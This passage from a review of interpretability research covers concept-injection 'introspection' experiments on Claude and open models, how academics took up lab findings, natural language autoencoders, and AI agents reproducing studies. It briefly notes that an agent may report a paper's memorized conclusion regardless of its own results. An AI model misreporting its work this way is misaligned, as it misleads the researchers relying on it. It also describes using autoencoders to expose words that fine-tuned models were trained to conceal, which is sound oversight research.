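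Poor transcoders can explain some of these failed tests, but not all. Patching needs no transcoder, and it revealed nothing at the newline in Gemma 2 2B. Ma and Rui found almost nothing when they patched the small Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, and Maar and colleagues' steering vectors had little effect at the newline in most models.

The small models therefore most likely have no plan at the newline and instead read the rhyme from the end of the previous line when they need it, perhaps a few words ahead. They may still plan on a smaller scale, since a model can prepare for "accountant" without being able to prepare a whole line of verse.

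The evidence supports the claim about rhyme planning only in part. At least two open models store information about the rhyme at the newline and use it to finish the next line, so the effect is not unique to Claude. Most of the open models tested do not, including one with 70 billion parameters. Outsiders still can't test Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, but Anthropic could resolve much of the remaining doubt by repeating the position test on all 25 poems and adding Ma and Rui's patching experiment. The patching experiment would show whether Claude's own activations at the newline control the rhyme, without anyone having to choose a feature.

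## Introspection: open models showed the effect, and controls narrowed its meaning

Researchers could ask a model about its computation instead of tracing it from outside. But language models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so a model can describe itself convincingly without examining its computation. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published an experiment designed to test whether a model can detect its own internal states. He put a known concept into Claude's activations and asked whether the model noticed an "injected thought". The best Claude models reported the thought and named it correctly about a fifth of the time.

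Several open-weight models have since given similar reports. But control experiments by outside researchers suggest that the models often detect only that something is unusual, and that much of their success at naming the concept may come from the steering itself.

### Concept injection

The procedure in Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, has four steps:

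1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread." and record the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the answer. Subtract the average of the same recording for many other words. The difference is the concept vector for bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half the trials.
3. Steer the model with the concept vector at the same layer, from just before the words "Trial 1" to the end of its answer.
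4. Ask: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

Another Claude model graded the answers. An answer passed only if it was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a steered model tends to mention the concept anyway, and could then infer from its own words that something is wrong. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then changed its answer.

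Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of trials at best, with the concept injected at the most favourable layer (about two-thirds of the way through the model) and at a suitable strength. With weaker steering the model usually failed to detect the concept, and with stronger steering it produced rambling text about it. The publicly released Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials when Lindsey injected nothing, so a true false-positive rate above about 3% is unlikely.

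Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate and must depend causally on that state. The influence must be internal, so the model can't simply read its own output. The model must also represent the state as its own. A model with an impulse to say "love" might answer "I am thinking about love" without meeting this last criterion. Lindsey acknowledges that he did not demonstrate it directly, but he argues indirectly that a vector for bread should make "bread" more likely, not "yes", so a correct "yes" requires some further step.

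Lindsey also warns that the models may invent much of what they say about the experience. When he injected a vector for text in capitals, Opus 4.1 called the thought "overly intense", a description the experiment cannot confirm. Very strong random vectors, which stand for no known concept, still produced claims of detection in 9 of 100 trials. He takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

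In a separate experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the matching concept into the text before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason. Outside researchers have focused on the injected-thoughts experiment.

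### The effect in open models

Vogel tried a modified version of the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (December 2025). Vogel steered the model only while it processed a first message and a fixed reply, then switched the steering off and asked the model about it. A transformer stores the vectors that later tokens attend to, so any effect on the answer had to come from those stored vectors.

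The model answered no, but injecting "cat" raised its probability of answering yes from 0.15% to 0.52%. Vogel then added a text explaining how transformers could introspect and the abstract of Lindsey's article. With this text in the prompt, injecting "cat" raised the probability from 0.8% to 53%, and injecting "bread" raised it to 20%. With meaningless filler of the same length, the probability reached only 4% for "cat". The model could hardly name the concept, though. Even when the prompt made it claim a detection, the probability of "cat" peaked at about 0.5% in the layers Vogel examined.

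The same researcher extended this work with colleagues at Charles University in Prague. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, February 2026) tested nine concepts with 24 prompts. They read the probability of "yes" directly from the model, because measuring small shifts by sampling answers would take a very large number of samples. With the standard question alone, an injection raised the probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. With the explanatory text added, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

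Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. It reached 84%, compared with 50% for guessing, when the prompt contained meaningless filler and the question was only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". But the model could answer that question just because a concept was active, without representing that anyone had put it there. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory text reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

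To test identification, the team had the model choose the injected concept from a numbered list in shuffled order. They measured how much the choice Y revealed about the concept X with mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

A model that always chose correctly among nine concepts would score log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and one whose choices were unrelated to the injection would score zero. The standard question with the explanatory text gave 1.05 bits. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, about as much information as narrowing nine concepts down to three. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread". Detection with the best prompt was no better than chance, so the model can carry information about a concept without reporting an injection.

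In March 2026 Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, stayed closer to Lindsey's procedure but used much larger models. They built on open code by another researcher, Neev Parikh, and injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives the main results so far:

| Study | Model and prompt | Reports of an injection | False positives |
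|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, standard prompt | About 20%, counting only correct names | 0 of 100 |
| Vogel | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with explanatory text | 53% for "cat", 20% for "bread" | 0.8% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | The same, nine concepts | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, standard prompt | 53.9% at the best layer | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, standard prompt | 31.7% at the best layer | 0 of 50 |

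The figures are not directly comparable because the second and third rows are probabilities and the last two rows exclude incoherent answers, which were common at some layers and strengths. Thirty trials without a false positive are compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 10%.

### "Apple"

The models Lederman and Mahowald tested were much worse at naming the injected concept than at reporting an injection. Correct identification peaked at 13.9% in Qwen and 12.9% in Llama. "Apple" was the most common wrong answer in both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21.3% of Llama's. Wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whereas partial access to the injected concept should have produced words resembling it.

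Three further experiments separated detecting an injection from identifying the concept. When the pair made the model output the concept word before the question, identification improved more than detection at every layer. When they stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections nearly as often, but at later layers it mentioned the concept much less. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. With one injection layer, they appeared after about 43 words on average, compared with about 12 for wrong names. The pair conclude that the models detect an anomaly, then guess, and that continued steering sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word.

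This need not contradict the 1.66 bits, even though Pearson-Vogel's team had switched off the steering and the model had to answer with a number. Information can persist in a model without the model recognising it as an injected thought, and the team accepts that its test can't distinguish the two.

### Does steering just make the model say yes?

The simplest alternative explanation is that steering disturbs the model and makes all its answers less certain. The model normally answers no when asked about injected thoughts, so less certainty would produce more yeses. Lindsey had tested this by steering Opus 4.1 while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yeses.

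Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, objected that counting yes and no answers can miss a general shift towards yes. A model's preference for yes is its score for yes minus its score for no, before softmax. Suppose steering raises this difference by 5 for every question. If a factual question starts at −10, the probability of yes rises from about 0.005% to 0.7%, and the model still answers no. If the injection question starts at −4, the same shift raises the probability from 2% to 73%. Godet measured the difference directly in Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model and found that steering moved "Do you detect an injected thought?" and "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" towards yes in much the same way. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, report matching shifts in Llama 3.1 8B.

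Vogel's results are harder to explain as a general disturbance. With the explanatory text, the "cat" injection multiplied the odds of a yes by about 150 on the injection question, but by only about five on factual questions. Without the text, it multiplied the odds on the injection question by only 3.5, and a general disturbance could well explain that smaller shift.

Lederman and Mahowald used more demanding control questions. They kept the format of the injection prompt, including the statement that half the trials were controls, but asked about something absurd. At one setting, the steered Qwen model claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. The format therefore produces some false yeses, though the model said yes less often to these questions than to the real one at the same layers.

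Lederman and Mahowald also asked the steered model whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, it answered yes about as often as when asked about itself, which suggests a bias toward yes at those layers. At some early layers, it answered yes much less often about the other model, and in the first version of the paper they treated this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. But the prompt about the other model was much longer. Long prompts about the model itself produced equally low rates of yes answers, and a short prompt about another model produced much higher rates, though often still lower than those for the model itself. In the revised paper, they explain why they lost confidence in their earlier interpretation.

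Godet then devised a test without a yes-or-no answer. The model saw five numbered sentences, Godet steered it on one of them, and it had to say which. A bias towards yes can't help, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Gemma 3 27B chose correctly in 98% of 50 predictions at its best layer. Godet had not expected this to work in such small models and became considerably less sceptical.

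Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made the test harder. They steered the model at one of ten tokens or not at all, and allowed the answer "none":

| Model | Right position, when steered | "None", when not steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random vectors of the same length gave results below the 10% expected from guessing, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the success. The team had selected the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary trials, so the percentages are higher than they would be for typical concepts. Still, these localization tests largely rule out a bias toward answering yes as a complete explanation.

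### An injection, or anything odd?

A model may be able to identify the steered sentence just by picking the one that differs from the others. A reader repeated Godet's test but changed the text of one sentence instead of the model's activations. When asked which sentence contained the injected thought, Qwen2.5-14B picked the altered sentence every time if it had typos and 87% of the time if it was translated into French.

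Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this explanation in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), using Lindsey's original question. They added trials in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the ordinary trials, but they also frequently reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. In a second version, the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "neither".

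One could reply that a person might also mistake a suggestion for a spontaneous thought. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. They argue only that, in Lindsey's design, "my activations were changed" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so his results can't show which one the model reports. They don't conclude that models lack introspection.

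Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, raise a related worry that an intervention might cause a correct report without acting through the state being reported. They still consider detection of an injected vector the best existing test, because a vector for bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the experiment to models that process images. On each trial, the model has to name the main object in a picture, say whether a concept was injected, and name that concept. This lets researchers distinguish correct reports from those in which the model treats the injected concept as something it sees.

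### Gates that say no

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the components behind detection in Gemma 3 27B. This was not an independent check, because some of the team came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and Lindsey was a member, but the model and the code are open. The team used one lab's released dictionaries, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, to help explain another lab's finding.

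The researchers found two kinds of feature. "Gates", mostly in later layers, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers", in the layers just after the injection, respond to disturbances in particular directions and suppress the gates. Each of the hundreds of thousands of carriers contributes little, but when enough are active, the model no longer answers "No" by default.

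To test the gates, the team steered the model but reset the leading gates to their values from a run without steering. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's ability to name the concept fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, which supports the view that detection and identification use largely separate mechanisms. When the team instead copied the gates' steered values into a run without steering, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

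The team also argued that vectors don't trigger detection simply by pointing towards "yes". If they did, the opposite vector should never trigger it. The team subtracted one concept vector from another and steered the model both ways along the resulting direction. For concepts that the model usually detected, both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs.

Training after the base-model stage seems to give models the ability to tell injections from control trials. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the open OLMo model, false positives fell to nearly zero only after direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training also seems to suppress correct reports. When the team removed a direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8%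 to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Something similar may happen in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where Pearson-Vogel's team found a strong tendency towards answering "yes" in the later layers that largely disappeared in the last two or three layers.

Zou and colleagues found a different mechanism in their localization task. Small groups of attention heads affected whether the model reported an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. Macar's team had found no single attention head that mattered much. The tasks probably explain the difference. Zou's team steered the model at one earlier token, so attention had to carry the information to the answer. In Lindsey's setup, the steering continues up to the answer, where the MLP layers can respond to it directly.

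### Detection, identification and the word "introspection"

Reproductions in several open models from different companies confirm the detection claim. Some of these models can report injections at a rate well above their false-positive rate, and localization tests support this without relying on the model to answer yes. The result doesn't extend to every model or prompt. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, while Pearson-Vogel's team got 79 to 94% accuracy from the same model when they added any of the texts they tested to the prompt. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

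The identification claim needs qualifying. Models name the right concept more often than chance, but steering makes that word more likely whether or not the model has recognised anything. The list test shows that information about some concepts remains after the steering stops. Nobody has shown that the model uses this information to recognise an injected thought, and the "apple" result suggests it often doesn't.

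Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition. The successful trials give reasonable evidence for Lindsey's first three criteria. The evidence so far does not support the fourth, that the model represents the state as its own. The gate circuit explains how a disturbance can lead the model to answer yes, but a simple detector of unusual activity could work the same way. "Anomaly detection" therefore describes the evidence from open models better than "introspection" does. Claude may do more than detect anomalies, but outsiders can't run injection experiments on it, and Lindsey's experiment did not include the manipulated prompts that misled the open models.

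## Did reproduction bring academic acceptance?

Outside researchers were testing the introspection claim within about two months after Anthropic published it on its website. University researchers had once paid much less attention to such articles. Open reproductions and releases may explain the change, since they gave academics something to use and check. They clearly made the more expensive methods usable. It is less clear that they made academics believe the claims, because some claims spread without being reproduced, and the labs' reputation and staff also influenced academics.

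### Two research communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that studied language models separately. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had analyzed neural networks since about 2016 and had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. Mechanistic interpretability researchers began with image models in 2020 and turned to language models in 2021. Many came from outside NLP, drawn by the argument that AI might threaten human survival.

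Until mid-2023 the newer community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some members opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI progress. Many NLP researchers did not know the community existed. When its members began submitting papers to conferences, NLP researchers complained that the papers reinvented old methods such as probing.

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that NLP researchers later adopted the label "mechanistic" partly because students and funders wanted it. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants. Saphra and Wiegreffe rely heavily on social media posts, which are better evidence that the quarrel happened than of why it faded.

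In October 2024 they wrote that mechanistic researchers were submitting to general machine-learning conferences but not to the specialised NLP venues. That was already changing, as Lieberum and colleagues published Gemma Scope at BlackboxNLP the same year, and Hanna and colleagues presented circuit-tracer there in November 2025.

### From web article to conference paper

The last column of this table gives early, clear cases of peer-reviewed use, though there may be earlier ones:

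| Claim on the web | First open reproduction or release | Peer-reviewed paper that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, March 2022 | Replications printed with the article | None identified; Singh and colleagues (ICML 2024) trained their own models |
| Superposition in toy networks, September 2022 | Replications printed with the article | None identified |
| Conjecture's SAEs, December 2022 | Cunningham and Riggs, June 2023 | The replicators' own paper, ICLR 2024 |
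| Features in Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | Gemma Scope, July 2024 | Kantamneni and colleagues, ICML 2025 |
| Crosscoders, October 2024 | Kissane and colleagues, October 2024 | Minder and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 |
| Circuit tracing, March 2025 | circuit-tracer, May 2025 | The library's own paper, BlackboxNLP 2025 |
| Introspection, October 2025 | Open-model tests by December 2025 | None identified |

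Crosscoders are the clearest case of academic work building on a reproduction, because Minder and colleagues tested the crosscoder that Kissane's team had released. Singh and colleagues did not need a reproduction, because they could train a two-layer model themselves from a description of the idea.

Cost probably explains the difference. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the expense of training a full set of SAEs had limited research outside industry. Hanna and colleagues made a similar point about software in 2025. Researchers had several libraries for training SAEs and had published many studies using them, but there was only one library for finding circuits of features, and few studies of such circuits. This fits the view that researchers use the methods they have tools for, although tracing circuits is also harder and newer than training an SAE.

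The papers in the table also show that academics who used the labs' work did not always agree with it, and the open releases made it easier for them to disagree. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope to show that SAE probes rarely beat simple baselines, and Minder and colleagues found an artefact in crosscoders.

User counts are weak evidence about academics. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had counted at least 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025, but anyone with a browser could make one, so the total includes graphs made by people following a tutorial. Citation counts would not settle the question either, because a paper that uses an open release will usually cite the lab's article too.

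### Reputation, preprints and people

Saphra and Wiegreffe offer the best evidence that a lab's reputation matters. They report that Anthropic's SAE article of October 2023 prompted a rush of follow-up work, and they list seven NLP papers from 2018 to 2023 on sparse coding, a closely related idea. Those papers did not have a similar effect. The Pythia SAE paper also came out a few weeks before Anthropic's article. However, Anthropic's article was unusually detailed, and much of the NLP work dealt with older kinds of model, so reputation was not the only difference.

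The idea of superposition gained wider acceptance than its reproductions could justify. Outsiders had confirmed it only in toy networks, yet Hanna and colleagues wrote in their peer-reviewed paper that it was the likely reason real neurons respond to many concepts. The most complete reproduction, the code companion to *Toy Models of Superposition*, dates from spring 2024, when research on SAEs was already well under way, so it cannot have caused that research. Academic teaching has also drawn directly on the labs' articles. For example, course notes from the Bau Lab, a university research group, use Anthropic's account to introduce induction heads.

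Preprints probably mattered less. Anthropic posted the induction-heads article on the preprint server arXiv six months after the web version, which made it easier to find and cite. But Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the 2023 SAE article as a blog post, so academics did not need a preprint to take a claim seriously.

People also moved between the groups. Tom Lieberum replicated induction heads as a master's student in 2022 and was first author of Gemma Scope at Google DeepMind two years later. Hoagy Cunningham, who had replicated Conjecture's SAE experiments, co-authored Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku at Anthropic. By September 2025, Sharkey and colleagues had published a joint list of open problems in an academic journal, and their co-authors included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, MIT and Harvard.

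Academics who took up circuit tracing in 2025 were partly adopting a method that other academics had helped develop. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (NeurIPS 2024), by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, used transcoders to trace circuits before Anthropic published its own version. Dunefsky was at Yale and Chlenski at Columbia.

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS, a programme for new AI safety researchers, as a key way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. In August 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) advertised a fellowship that required no experience and offered a stipend, housing support and supervision by Neel Nanda. A programme like this can produce both the people who reproduce a result and the people who later write papers about it, so the reproduction could come before the papers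 without having caused them.

A better test would compare claims that one lab published at about the same time, some with code and trained models and some without. It would count only later papers on these claims by people with no tie to the lab. If the claims with code and models led to many more of these papers, the lab's reputation alone could not explain the difference.

### How independent were the reproducers?

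Many of the researchers who reproduced the work had ties to the original authors. Anthropic invited the researchers whose replications it published in 2022. Nanda, who replicated its SAE work in 2023, was a former employee. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who were lead authors on the circuit-tracing articles, co-wrote both the circuit-tracer paper and the joint report that judged the reproductions successful.

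This contact had practical benefits. Lin reports that Anthropic spent significant time helping other organisations implement circuit tracing properly. Four teams then split the work of building and comparing eleven kinds of transcoder, which would have been slow for any one of them. Help with implementation also makes a failed reproduction easier to interpret.

But people who learn a method from its inventors may also adopt their assumptions about what counts as success. Outsiders are more likely to choose a different test, as Samuel Marks did when he checked Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries on longer texts.

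A successful reproduction is stronger evidence when the team worked alone, but a failed one is stronger when the team had checked its method with the original authors. A team can get both benefits if the original authors only answer technical questions, and the team chooses the tests and writes the conclusions itself.

Financial or personal ties do not always make researchers lenient. Google DeepMind's staff published some of the most damaging results about their own SAEs, and Anthropic's fellowship programme produced evidence against superposition.

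### Releasing the models with the article

Outsiders waited two months for Anthropic's open circuit-tracing code. In May 2026, the company released *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) together with code and trained models for open-weight models. The paper describes a method for translating an activation vector into English. Its co-authors include Dan Mossing, Jeff Wu and Evan Hubinger, who had all replicated Anthropic's toy models as outsiders in 2022.

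A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector in place of a token's usual vector and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

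FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The team first trained both parts on summaries of the text that produced each vector, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often made false claims about the text, such as naming a historical source that does not appear in it. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens.

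The team also returned to the rabbit rhyme, this time in Claude Opus 4.6. They changed the description at the newline from a rabbit to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and steered Claude at the newline with the difference between them. This worked about half the time, giving lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The result extends Anthropic's planning finding to a second Claude model, but only for one poem, and outsiders can't inspect this model either.

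Several outside groups tested the released NLAs within months. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark used all four of the open models Anthropic had covered. They did word-analogy arithmetic, such as king − man + woman, on the activations and gave the result to the verbalizer. At the most informative position, 80 to 87% of descriptions contained the expected answer ("queen" in this example), and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. In cases where the third word's activation alone never produced the answer, the combined vector still did 77 to 82% of the time.

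They then subtracted a model's activations from those of a copy fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The NLAs named the secret for most such copies. The NLAs were better than a baseline without access to activations at detecting models that narrow fine-tuning had caused to misbehave broadly, but worse than the best existing methods. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the NLAs to fine-tuned copies without subtracting the original model's activations, and the descriptions included the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions.

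These results confirm that the descriptions carry information about the activations of open models, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) disputes that they explain what the model is doing. A verbalizer could score well by repeating the text that produced the activation, and an investigator would learn nothing new from that.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from Chalnev, who independently invented a closely related method. Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But linear probes classified the same activations better, and Chalnev did not take the 95.7% result as proof that the descriptions were good.

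The two outside tests used NLAs that Anthropic had already trained, so they did not test whether the training recipe works for other researchers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained new NLAs for Qwen3-8B, but Bazzani was an Anthropic Fellow and Mossing had co-written the original article. The new NLAs' scores improved on every test over the first 100 training steps. By step 500, they had become worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a passage of prose was written, though reconstruction was still improving. This supports the critics' point that better reconstruction does not necessarily mean a more useful description.

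### AI agents as reproducers

AI agents may greatly reduce the work of reproducing results. Bai and colleagues, at the University of Chicago and Carnegie Mellon, included ten replications by AI agents among the 30 projects they examined in February 2026. Each agent received a goal and a hypothesis from an established paper, then planned and ran the experiments. But an agent may have memorized the paper's conclusion and report it regardless of its own results.

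The team built a second system of agents to check all 30 projects. It found 67 of the 87 failures that human judges had found, and 51 that they had missed. The judges needed an average of 2.2 hours per project. The system's agreement with them was above 80%, but fell to about 45% when it could not run the code. The comparison is limited because the three judges were among the study's authors and only one of them assessed each project. The system also ran on Anthropic's Claude Code, so it would not be a fully independent check on Anthropic's research.

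A November 2026 study gives an idea of the cost of replication, though here a person did the replicating and the AI was the subject. Takehi and colleagues at MIT had reported in a web post that GPT-6 Astra could read and repair small neural networks from their weights alone. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 in 193 runs that cost $83.38. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment and added null controls, including ten untrained networks, all of which Claude correctly identified as untrained.

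The most striking result held up. By editing the weights of a small language model, Claude raised its score on a mathematics test from 6.7% to 58.1%, compared with a rise from 7.9% to 48.1% in the original. But a control showed that about a third of the gain came from making the model's choice of words more random. Claude did not reproduce another result. GPT-6 Astra had correctly named the language each of three small models was trained on, but Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, although only one of the three was trained on English.

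The $83.38 covers only the use of Claude, not Kundu's time or the laptop on which Kundu trained most of the networks. That amount was enough because most of those networks were tiny. Reproducing Gemma Scope from scratch would still cost far more.
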